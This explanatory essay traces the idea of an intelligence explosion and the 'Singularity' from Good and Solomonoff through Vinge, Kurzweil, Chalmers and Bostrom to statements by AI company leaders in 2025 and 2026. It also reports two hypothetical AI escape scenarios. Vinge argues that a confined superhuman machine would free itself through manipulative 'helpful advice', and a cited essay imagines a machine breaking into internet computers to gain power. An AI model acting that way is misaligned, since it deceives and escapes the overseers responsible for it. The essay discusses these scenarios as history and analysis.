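Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, which he called "a bit high". He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. But he thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and he suggested that a community a hundred times as large might deliver the equivalent in a year. He hoped the machines could explain each new technology to people, and said people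 would be foolish to use one they could not understand.

Unlike Good, Solomonoff gave a reason for the cycle to speed up. His machines design cheaper hardware to run more machines like themselves, so their number grows, but they need not be any cleverer than a human scientist. He was aware of the difference between adding machines and making them cleverer, and reported that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had done well in several fields, had failed to find good methods for improving itself.

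### Diminishing returns

Neither Good nor Solomonoff seriously examined whether each improvement might be harder to find than the last, though Good raised the possibility in 1962. He wondered in a note whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too large. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the hope of an explosion would depend on specially bred human geniuses, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. One of the book's editors added that some problems might be so intractable that even a very intelligent machine would make little progress. The editor's example was psychical research, where there may have been nothing to discover, but the point applies to other subjects too.

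Two later essays develop this objection. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* suggests that if the effort of becoming more intelligent outweighs the benefit, a rational machine would have no reason to pursue it and would use the intelligence it had. *Why AI may not foom* argues that a self-improving machine's intelligence may well grow no faster than exponentially. A machine as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined would then progress at their rate and might take decades to double its intelligence.

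Solomonoff's model shows what difference this would make. His second equation implies that every halving of the cost of computing takes the same amount of work, equal to four years of work by the original community. The table gives the size of the community under this assumption and three others, with R set to 0.1.

| Cost of computing | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
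| Each halving takes the same work | 1.9 | 11.6 | no value |
| Each halving takes twice the work of the last | 1.9 | 4.0 | 19.3 |
| Halves every four years whoever works on it | 1.8 | 3.7 | 18.9 |
| Never falls | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Growth becomes infinite only in the first row. This requires both the constant amount of work and the feedback from cheaper computing to more scientists. If either is missing, growth is at most exponential. For the first five years, however, the size of the community is nearly the same in the top three rows.

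The reply to the objection is that returns can diminish without preventing an explosion. If each halving takes twice as much work as the last but the workforce has also doubled, each halving takes the same time and growth is exponential. If the work rises by a factor smaller than 2, the workforce grows faster than the work, each halving eventually takes less time than the one before, and the model still reaches infinity. Growth is slower than exponential only if the factor is larger than 2.

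Solomonoff's evidence suggests that each halving of the cost of computing took more work than the last. The cost had been halving at a steady rate while the number of computer scientists grew, and by his equation that growth should have made the halvings come faster. If the profession had grown tenfold in thirty years, each halving would have taken about 1.36 times the work of the last, and the infinity would come after about 21 years instead of 11. If it had grown a hundredfold, the factor would be 1.85 and the infinity would be more than a century away, which few people would call an explosion.

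Returns might also increase. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff wrote that a machine n times as powerful should be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share all their information, while human scientists have to communicate through speech and writing. Good's worry about brains too large to organise suggests that returns might instead diminish, though neither man had data to support his view.

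Even *Why AI may not foom* does not rule out a sudden change. It allows that a machine improving its own design only slowly might still take over many industries or break into a large share of the computers on the internet, then use the extra computing power to become superintelligent.

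## How did Vernor Vinge turn the idea into "the Singularity"?

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, took the name "Singularity" from black holes. By his own account, he first used it on a conference panel in 1982, and he put it into print in January 1983. Writing fiction had led him to the horizon claim, that people cannot foresee what happens after smarter minds appear, because he could not write convincingly about a mind better than his own. In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he combined this with the explosion claim, that intelligent machines would design ever more intelligent ones. The paper predicted that the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2030 and named earlier thinkers who had anticipated it.

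### The story nobody could write

In his last year of high school, in 1962, Vinge wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In his introduction to the resulting story, in Barnes & Noble's *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls describing the plot at length to his younger sister. She replied, "Except for the part about the chimpanzee, it sounds pretty dull." He decided to write about the chimpanzee first. In "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* published in 1966, a chimpanzee shares his thinking with a computer that is still connected, by mistake, to the US government's central files. He knows every official secret but has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, so readers can easily follow him.

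John W. Campbell, who had written "The Last Evolution" thirty years earlier, bought the story. Vinge planned a sequel about the human hero. In a note for a 1987 collection, quoted in LessWrong's *Vinge's Law*, he said that he never wrote it but once tried something similar. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) identifies the rejected story as the planned sequel, which doesn't quite match Vinge's note. The letter's wording depends on Vinge's memory, and he gave no date for it.

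Vinge concluded from the refusal that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He also drew a larger conclusion, that a world run by such minds would be beyond human understanding. Campbell had objected only to putting such a mind on the page, which is a different problem, since a novelist who can't invent a great general's plans can still report that he won the war.

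### "A kind of singularity"

Vinge described the 1982 panel in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*. He spoke at an artificial intelligence conference alongside others including the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. Vinge said that human-level AI would shake the world, but that whatever followed superhuman AI would be fundamentally unintelligible. He liked to explain the difference by imagining Mark Twain brought to the twenty-first century in a time machine. Twain would understand the century within a day or two and probably enjoy himself, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought he had added only the term "Singularity" on the panel, since other people had been discussing superhuman machines since the 1950s.

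Vinge's column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", which he thought would be as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. He complained that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war that slowed progress enough to keep the future world intelligible.

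The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* gives Vinge's column as its earliest example of the word and includes a request to readers for older ones. It defines the word as a point at which technology radically transforms society, especially through machines that outpace people. Ulam's 1958 sentence arguably fits the first part of this definition but not the part about machines.

The dictionary's later examples show how quickly the word spread among writers and how loosely they used it. In Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), the word means a time when change comes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people, which is closer to the acceleration claim. The story credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge". By 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was making fun of the believers, who thought it pointless to work in doomed industries like microelectronics. Vinge's own wording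 changed from "a kind of singularity" in 1983 to "this Technological Singularity" in the 1987 note, and in 1993 he said he would call the event simply "the Singularity".

### The people who missed it

In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge replaced the nuclear war with a better device, the "bobble". Walton's *Murder in deep time* (2009) describes bobbles as impenetrable mirrored spheres inside which time stops. People use them for many purposes, and those who are inside one when everybody else vanishes come out to an empty planet. The novel is set 50 million years in the future, when about 300 people are left (Publishers Weekly, *Marooned in Realtime*).

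Vinge never settles what happened to the rest. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* suggests that he favoured the theory of two astronauts in the book, that people became too intelligent to stay interested in the earth. Early in the twenty-third century, one group of slightly superhuman people learns to distil antimatter from the sun and build a time machine. Two years later, a slightly cleverer population finds these projects boring. The survivors can describe the approach to the event in some detail, but nobody who went through it is there to describe it to them. This neatly answers Campbell's objection, because Vinge never has to supply the thoughts of the people who left.

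For his later novels, Vinge invented a galaxy with regions where superhuman intelligence is impossible. He called this a "magical assumption" that let him go on writing about spaceships.

### Which part of the black hole?

A black hole's singularity is at its centre, where the equations give an infinite density. The event horizon is the surface around the singularity from which nothing can return. If the Sun collapsed into a black hole, its horizon would be about 3 kilometres from the centre, and that distance is proportional to the black hole's mass.

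Ruffini and Wheeler (1971), in *Introducing the black hole*, described an observer falling in along with the collapsing matter. Once he has crossed the horizon, no force can hold him back, and growing tidal forces tear him apart a finite time later. If he fell into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which is about four million times as heavy as the Sun, he would notice nothing special as he crossed the horizon and would then last a minute at most.

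Popular accounts often confuse a black hole's singularity, at its centre, with the horizon at its edge. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* has Vinge comparing his event to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". Vinge was not consistent either. The *Omni* sentence concerns the centre, but when he recalled the panel, he explained the comparison by how little information anyone can get out of a black hole, which is due to the horizon. In his 1998 replies to critics, he called his idea a "prediction horizon" but described it as a place where a smooth, simple model fails, which is what happens at the singularity.

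Vinge's main claim was that forecasters' models would stop working, which in a black hole happens at the singularity in the centre, not at the event horizon. The horizon hides what is inside from people outside, but they can still make predictions about it. Ruffini and Wheeler could say what happens to the observer because the same equations hold on both sides. Nobody can see the future anyway, so a barrier that only blocked the view would leave forecasters no worse off.

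A friend of Vinge's in robotics accepted everything except the claim that the future would become unintelligible. He said this would not affect anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as he intended to do. The event horizon is a better image for this objection, because someone whose own mind grew along with the machines might pass the critical point without noticing, while the people who stayed behind lost track of him.

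Neither part of the black hole comparison should be taken to mean that progress becomes infinite. Vinge admitted in 1998 that this suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He rather liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, though he saw that it sounded religious. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) pointed out that a mathematical singularity can be any place where a function loses some regular property. For example, the graph of |x| has a corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1 although nothing becomes infinite.

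### Four routes and a runaway

The 1993 paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opens with the prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge listed four ways in which it might happen:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman mind.
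- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge expected the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. So far he has been wrong, as the first route was well ahead by 2026.

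Vinge argued that having several routes made the event more likely. In a later talk, Vinge (2010) still counted this among the strongest arguments. He had also added a route he called Digital Gaia, in which networks of tiny sensors and processors bring the physical world to life. But more routes help only if they can fail separately. Suppose each of the original four has a 30 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. But Vinge said the first three depended largely on better hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent.

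Vinge next wrote that superhuman minds would make progress much faster, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent minds, "on a still-shorter time scale". From the human point of view, this would overturn all the old rules, perhaps in an instant. Here he joined the explosion claim to the horizon claim by making the explosion the cause of the horizon. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), he called his view "very narrow" compared with other apocalyptic visions. It was narrow in its cause, since everything followed from machines smarter than people, but he still told Kelly that things beyond that point were "completely unknowable".

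Vinge's closest comparison was the rise of humans among the animals. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because they have to try things out in the world and die if they fail. People can imagine the consequences first, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at much higher speed would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals.

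The comparison is a better reason to expect one great jump in speed than a series of jumps, each sooner than the last, because humans did not produce a better brain within a few generations. Imagination can also replace experiments only where the imagined world is accurate. Even if a machine could design a new chip in a second, the chip would still take time to manufacture.

By 2010 Vinge had come to think the Cambrian explosion might be a better precedent. Half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared within a few million years, and he thought the coming decades might bring a similar variety of minds. The change matters because the earlier comparison has one winner, while in the new one the main question is whether the first minds to arrive would leave room for others.

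### Fast minds and strange minds

Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had suggested that people could lock up superhuman machines or bind them with rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge replied that even a "weakly superhuman" machine, one that thinks as people do but faster, would escape if locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, each hour for them would give it 114 years to plan, and it would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free.

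Vinge thought a "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from a human mind in more than speed. He couldn't say exactly what it would be like, but he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far more richly than speech allows, and to copy, merge and divide parts of themselves as a problem required. There might then be no fixed number of them.

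The horizon claim depends on a mind of this sort. A fast but otherwise human mind might do a century of science in an hour, but human scientists could study the results and eventually catch up. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence was really about fast minds, which are also the easiest kind for a novelist to write. According to LessWrong's page, the writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

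It is much less certain that minds can be strange in this way than that they can be fast, and Vinge's main evidence for strange minds is the dog. In 1998 he said his intuition still favoured the strong version, but a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible. On that view, a superhuman creature might have extraordinary intuition, sorting vast numbers of facts without being aware of it, and yet make its decisions with something not much deeper than a human mind.

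### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He thought the same competition would defeat attempts to build safe rules of conduct into machines, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals.

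This is a good argument against one country giving up the technology alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that rivals could verify. It also fits badly with what he said about prisons. If nobody can control a superhuman machine, the first country to build one gains no lasting advantage, so a government that believed Vinge would have no reason to build it.

The danger is greater if nobody knows which step is the final one, because every earlier step brings a benefit. In 1998 Vinge sketched a story in which two states race to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that the first to succeed will win for good. They spy on each other with ever better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take huge risks. He thought this might be an extinction event.

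Vinge thought people could still influence how the Singularity happened by choosing its starting conditions, although they might not know which choices were right. He wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with something small. For a time he hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer route. He gave up this hope when he considered that amplified humans would bring with them millions of years of evolved competitiveness, which a machine built from scratch might not have.

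### The dates and the signs

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a friend, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge based his estimate mostly on the steady improvement of hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most of the participants had agreed with Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A more optimistic minority thought that the largest computers already had at least a thousandth of the brain's power, while some others suspected that the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than existing machines.

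If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold increase takes 15 years and a ten-billionfold increase takes 50, so the pessimists' date would be about 2042. But Vinge thought that with so large a gap, people might never automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and improvement would level off in the early 2000s. There would be no runaway. The result would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress, much as Stent had predicted.

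He also listed signs that the event was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, eventually causing true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He thought the time this took had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age. People in other creative fields would face the same difficulty as science fiction writers. The event would still probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

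In 1998 he added a more specific test. He would bet against a singularity if people kept building large systems by conventional software engineering, and for one if the most powerful systems came to depend on unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, so that engineers described them in terms more suitable for animals. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) suggested that programming might come to resemble training or teaching.

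As of December 2026, with four years of his window left, most of these signs match what he expected. The 1998 test is the most impressive because he said in advance what would count against him. The leading AI systems are neural networks that people train but do not fully understand. They do skilled work in programming and mathematics and help develop their own successors. Superintelligence is now a common subject of public debate, although the internet would have spread ideas faster anyway. The speed of individual processors did level off in the mid-2000s, but engineers kept increasing total computing power by running many processors at once.

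The clearest exception is the lasting, general unemployment that Vinge predicted, which has not occurred. The Singularity itself has not happened either, since people still surpass AI at some things and direct human affairs.

Progress has also been more gradual than Vinge feared. He distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. In a 2008 essay quoted by Gizmodo, he argued that a hard takeoff was possible, pointing to how quickly malicious software can spread and how much faster early humans changed things than other animals did. He always hoped for a soft takeoff. Several years of visible progress are encouraging, but they don't rule out a sudden jump later.

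### Finding the predecessors

Vinge looked for predecessors only after he had named the idea. He recalled in 2001 that he did this when NASA asked him for a talk, about ten years after the panel. The paper lists them by decade, with Ulam's sentence for the 1950s and Good's paragraph for the 1960s, followed by the science fiction writers, who increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge thought Ulam's sentence left out superhuman minds and Good's paragraph left out the most disturbing consequences. He gave no evidence that any of his predecessors had influenced the next, although his account makes them look like a tradition that was gradually gathering strength. He omitted Butler, Campbell's own early stories, and Solomonoff's 1985 equations, which would have given his runaway the mechanism it lacked.

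Some of Good's thinking probably reached Vinge long before 1982, though Vinge didn't say whether that included the intelligence explosion. He clearly remembered hearing in the 1960s of Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He couldn't find where Good had written it and asked his readers for help.

Good and Stent were both still alive when others began to debate Vinge's version. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson lists them among the people he invited to comment in 1998, but neither is among the critics Vinge answered.

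### A future without it

In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, to the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think about the next ten thousand years. He admitted that his usual view made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, since events after a singularity were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" (Vinge, 2007). But if he was wrong, plans for more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal.

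He thought one plausible reason the Singularity might never happen was that nobody would work out how to write the software. Large projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could disguise it. Demand for better hardware would then fall because nobody could make proper use of it, and manufacturers would slow down even though physics still allowed improvement. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured old people in 2040 wandering their nursing homes and asking where the Singularity was.

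Vinge had earlier put the same worry into a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the best possible performance of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If computers had become a thousand times as powerful, they would have to reach a million times their original power to double the performance of their software. Exponential growth in hardware power would therefore produce only linear growth in software performance. In 1998 Vinge thought this was the most likely barrier to progress, but he did not claim that the law was true and admitted that he had not said how to measure the performance of software.

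Vinge conceded less in the talk than its title suggests. He had already allowed in 1993 that the event might never happen, and in 2007 he still called it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". That claim could be true even if a singularity would probably not happen, for example if the chances were 50 per cent for catastrophe, 30 per cent for a singularity and 20 per cent for anything else.

Vinge then sketched three futures without a Singularity. In the first, the nuclear powers again threaten each other with total destruction and eventually carry it out. In the second, a smaller and richer population enjoys a long golden age. In the third, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the third much more plausible than the golden age, and recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth so that one disaster could not kill everyone.

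## How did the meaning change after Vinge?

In Vinge's version, superhuman minds cause the Singularity and an unknowable future follows. His readers among the Extropians, a technological movement of the 1990s, kept the cause but treated the event as a goal. Ray Kurzweil's books attributed the Singularity to accelerating technology and dated it to 2045. Philosophers writing on the subject around 2010 concentrated on the claim that there would be an intelligence explosion, and some of them dropped the word "singularity". In 2025 and 2026, the heads of AI companies revived the word to say that a singularity was near or under way. Their laboratories adopted "recursive self-improvement" as a working term for AI that helps build better AI.

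### From believers to activists

The Extropians hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates their journal, *Extropy*, to 1988, the Extropy Institute to 1990 and its mailing list to 1991. Also in 1991, the Extropian Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Max More (2001), the journal's founder, later revised a list of Extropian coinages and mentioned "singularitarian" among the "obvious ones" he had not yet tried to add.

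On the Extropians mailing list, "Singularity" meant an intelligence explosion. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, wrote in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that what makes a Singularity is that smarter beings are better at inventing even smarter ones. Robin Hanson objected that each improvement might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it.

Yudkowsky replied with the speed argument described earlier, in which the researchers are programs and their computers become infinitely fast after four years. He concluded that such computers could complete any task, however hard it became. But making faster computers is itself a task, and his calculation assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work, which Hanson had questioned.

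Eugene Leitl (1996), another member of the list, denied that computers were still doubling in power: "We're in the saturation zone already." He pointed out that memory was hardly getting faster. He expected one more jump from machines with many processors, then a long wait for nanotechnology. Machines with many processors did bring a jump, and the gains have continued long enough to support the AI systems of 2026.

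Yudkowsky began his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996 and had revised it to version 1.2.5 by May 2001. It starts from the same puzzle about what happens "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". By 1999 he had moved on from describing the event to planning it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) listed the "technologies, efforts, resources, and actions required to reach the Singularity" and proposed an institution to organise the work. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. In a statement of principles from the same year, he described a Singularitarian as someone who thinks the Singularity is possible, secular and good, and who works to bring it about.

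At first, Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the singularity quickly. Within eight months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making one that was. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete". The Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

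Debate over Hanson's objection continued after the name changed. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long debate on their blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called going "foom". In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on the same question, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". In it he went back to Good's name for the process and now treated the return on each improvement as something to investigate.

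### Kurzweil's law

Most people learned the word through Kurzweil. He set out his "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), built *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) around it and restated his forecasts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The 2005 book defines the Singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This is mainly the acceleration claim. He expects smarter machines as a product of the general trend, and he expects people to merge with them.

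In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil argues that any evolutionary process, including technology, grows exponentially. He knew that particular technologies stop improving. *Making AI Inevitable* explains that he thought each one follows an S-curve, and that as it flattens, a new technology with a steeper curve takes over. In computing, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. On this view, the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially even though no single technology does.

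The *Singularity is Near Appendix* gives the law as equations. W is the world's knowledge, V the speed of computation and N the resources that people spend on it. Speed is proportional to knowledge, resources grow exponentially by themselves, and knowledge grows in proportion to the two multiplied together:

V = c₁W

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

Putting the first two equations into the third gives

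dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

With constant resources, knowledge would grow exponentially. Because resources also grow, the rate of growth rises exponentially too. Kurzweil called this "double exponential" growth. If knowledge started out growing by 5 per cent a year, after fifty years it would be 12 times as large with constant resources, but about 72,000 times as large if resources also grew by 5 per cent a year.

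Even this growth never becomes infinite, so Kurzweil's Singularity is not a mathematical singularity. The result depends heavily on the assumption about resources. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge, for instance because knowledge made people richer, the last equation would contain W² and the curve would be von Foerster's hyperbola.

The first equation is also open to doubt, because it implies that each addition to knowledge helps as much as the one before. *Making AI Inevitable* cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Keeping progress steady would then require doubling research effort every 13 years. Progress could still accelerate if effort grew faster than that, but the acceleration would come from the added effort rather than from rising returns.

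A smooth curve has no natural place for a singularity, so Kurzweil had to choose one. He put human-level AI at 2029 and the Singularity at 2045, when he expected the machines built that year to have a billion times the power of all human brains in 2005. He estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and acknowledged that a more detailed simulation would need more. Such errors have little effect on the date, since a requirement a thousand times higher would delay it by only ten doublings. The choice of threshold matters more. If computing power doubled every year and Kurzweil had set the threshold at a thousand times human capacity instead of a billion, his date would have been 2025.

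The sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates are also odd if AI is supposed to set off an intelligence explosion. Machines as capable as people would be working on AI throughout those years, yet his curve would continue much as it had when people did the work.

Kurzweil largely gave up Vinge's claim that events after the singularity cannot be predicted. He wrote that intelligence would spread out from the earth and reorganise the matter of the universe for computation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, nonetheless describes Kurzweil's version as an unmistakable break after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict.

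### Milestones chosen in hindsight

Kurzweil traced his law back to the beginning of the universe. One of his charts covers major events in evolution and history, from early life to the computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on scales where each step multiplies time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line because the gaps between events shrink toward the present.

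Critics object that people who choose milestones in hindsight know more about recent events and list more of them. This alone can produce the line. Suppose a historian names five events between a billion and 100 million years ago, five between 100 million and 10 million, and so on, down to five between 100 and 10 years ago. If the events are evenly spaced on the chart's logarithmic scale, each is about 1.6 times as old as the next, and the gap between the two is about 37 per cent of the older one's age. The chart would show a straight line whatever the real pace of history had been. It would also show history accelerating towards the historian's own time, even if the historian had lived in ancient Rome.

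Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists compiled by other people, including ones from an encyclopedia and a natural history museum, which showed the same trend. This answers the charge that he had picked the events to suit himself, but it doesn't remove the bias towards recent events, since the compilers all lived at about the same time and learned much the same history. The falling price of computing is better evidence for the law because nobody has to decide what counts as a milestone, but it covers only about a century and one kind of technology.

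Much of the data came from Theodore Modis, a forecaster who became Kurzweil's most persistent critic. Modis argued that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit, so Kurzweil had mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil answered that they disagreed only about how long the curve would take to level off. That describes the dispute fairly, but it weakens his case, because a law that holds only up to an unknown ceiling can't guarantee that the Singularity will come first.

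Modis himself had trouble predicting a ceiling. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent, though he said the forecast was only notional. *Making AI Inevitable* puts the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising. If it is hard to predict the ceiling for a percentage, which can't exceed 100, it must be much harder to predict one for technology as a whole.

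### The argument in premises

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", which turned Good's paragraph into an argument that other philosophers could take apart. He used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

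1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise is conditional on there being no obstacle, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop it.

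For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine that engineers could in principle emulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, people should be able to do so too. For the second, he argued that people will probably reach AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, and copying a brain may not be either, because people could make a perfect copy without learning how to make a better one. Machine learning fits the description well, because engineers have kept improving its results with more computing power and better methods.

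The third premise rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is the assumption missing from Good's paper. It rules out Walsh's series of machines, in which the first redesign adds 50 per cent to intelligence and the next adds only 17. If each generation instead improved on the last by 10 per cent, the 73rd would be about a thousand times as intelligent as the first, assuming intelligence could be measured this way. Chalmers gave reasons why the thesis might fail, including diminishing returns and limits to how intelligent anything can be, but he thought the burden of proof was on opponents.

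The argument doesn't need the cycle to speed up. If each of those 73 generations took six months, the whole series would take less than 37 years, which still counts as "soon after". Chalmers treated the speed explosion as a separate process that could combine with the intelligence explosion. *Making AI Inevitable* proposes a third, a "competition explosion", because rivals who fear one another will each hurry to build the next machine.

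Chalmers's paper helped to make the subject respectable. In 2012 the academic publisher Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The book included opponents such as Modis, whose chapter appeared with a response from Kurzweil. The plural "Hypotheses" was apt because contributors to the field were not all discussing the same event.

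### "Superintelligence" instead

Nick Bostrom instead responded to the confusion by dropping the word. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he complained that "singularity" had acquired too many unrelated senses and a utopian, almost religious aura, and said he would use more precise terms. "Superintelligence" names a kind of mind, so a writer can use it without taking a position on whether such a mind will arrive through smooth progress or a sudden explosion, or on whether people can foresee what it will do.

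The choice also reflected a longstanding distrust of extrapolating growth curves. In the late 1990s, Bostrom had argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that computing power can't grow exponentially forever. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilization occupies can grow at most with the cube of time. Between years 1,000 and 1,010 of its expansion, that volume could grow by only about 3 per cent, while something that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold. Bostrom thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would stop being useful evidence for forecasts well before that limit mattered, after about 2012, even if processors kept improving.

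In 2014 Bostrom therefore relied on surveys of experts, who mostly expected human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century. *Making AI Inevitable* argues that the surveys reintroduced singularitarian ideas. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the polls' organisers, and only 31 per cent of those asked replied. People who think the question silly are less likely to answer it, so these figures are a good reason to distrust the averages. They are weaker evidence that the experts got their dates from Vinge and Kurzweil, since people who worked on AI might have had their own reasons for choosing them.

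### How the Singularity became inevitable

*Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini, argues that people who disagree about the future of AI mostly disagree about how history works, and only secondarily about the technology. It describes "strong transformationalists", who believe that AI is certain to transform society, and weak ones, who think it likely. Bostrom belongs to the weak group because he made the outcome depend on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, neither of which is certain.

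Fisher and Severini trace the certainty that the Singularity will come to Vinge's 1983 column, in which he was surer that it would happen than of how. In 1993 he added the argument that nobody would give up so large a competitive advantage. Kurzweil then presented the trend as a law of the universe and called the Singularity our "destiny". Fisher and Severini find the same confidence in Altman, who in 2021 described technological progress as "unstoppable", and in Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Suleyman avoids talk of cosmic purpose but often writes as if technology had a will of its own.

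This account fits Kurzweil better than Vinge, who wrote only that the Singularity would happen if it was possible and acknowledged that it might not be. Butler had used the argument from competition in *Erewhon* long before either man was born.

Fisher and Severini point out that believing an event is inevitable can help bring it about. A company that thinks somebody will certainly build superintelligence has a reason to get there first. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave an example in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), where he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier". He also wrote that greatly accelerating the research was not the right thing for the field to do collectively, and he called for voluntary slowdowns. Yet he described a growing role for machines in their own development as "a natural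 conclusion of sustained technological progress".

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Altman revived the older word "singularity" in June 2025. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) declared that we had passed the event horizon, that "the takeoff has started" and that life so far was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Windows Central quotes the line he was proudest of, "From a relativistic perspective, the singularity happens bit by bit". As *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises it, feedback loops drive the change, with AI improving research and robots building the infrastructure for more powerful AI.

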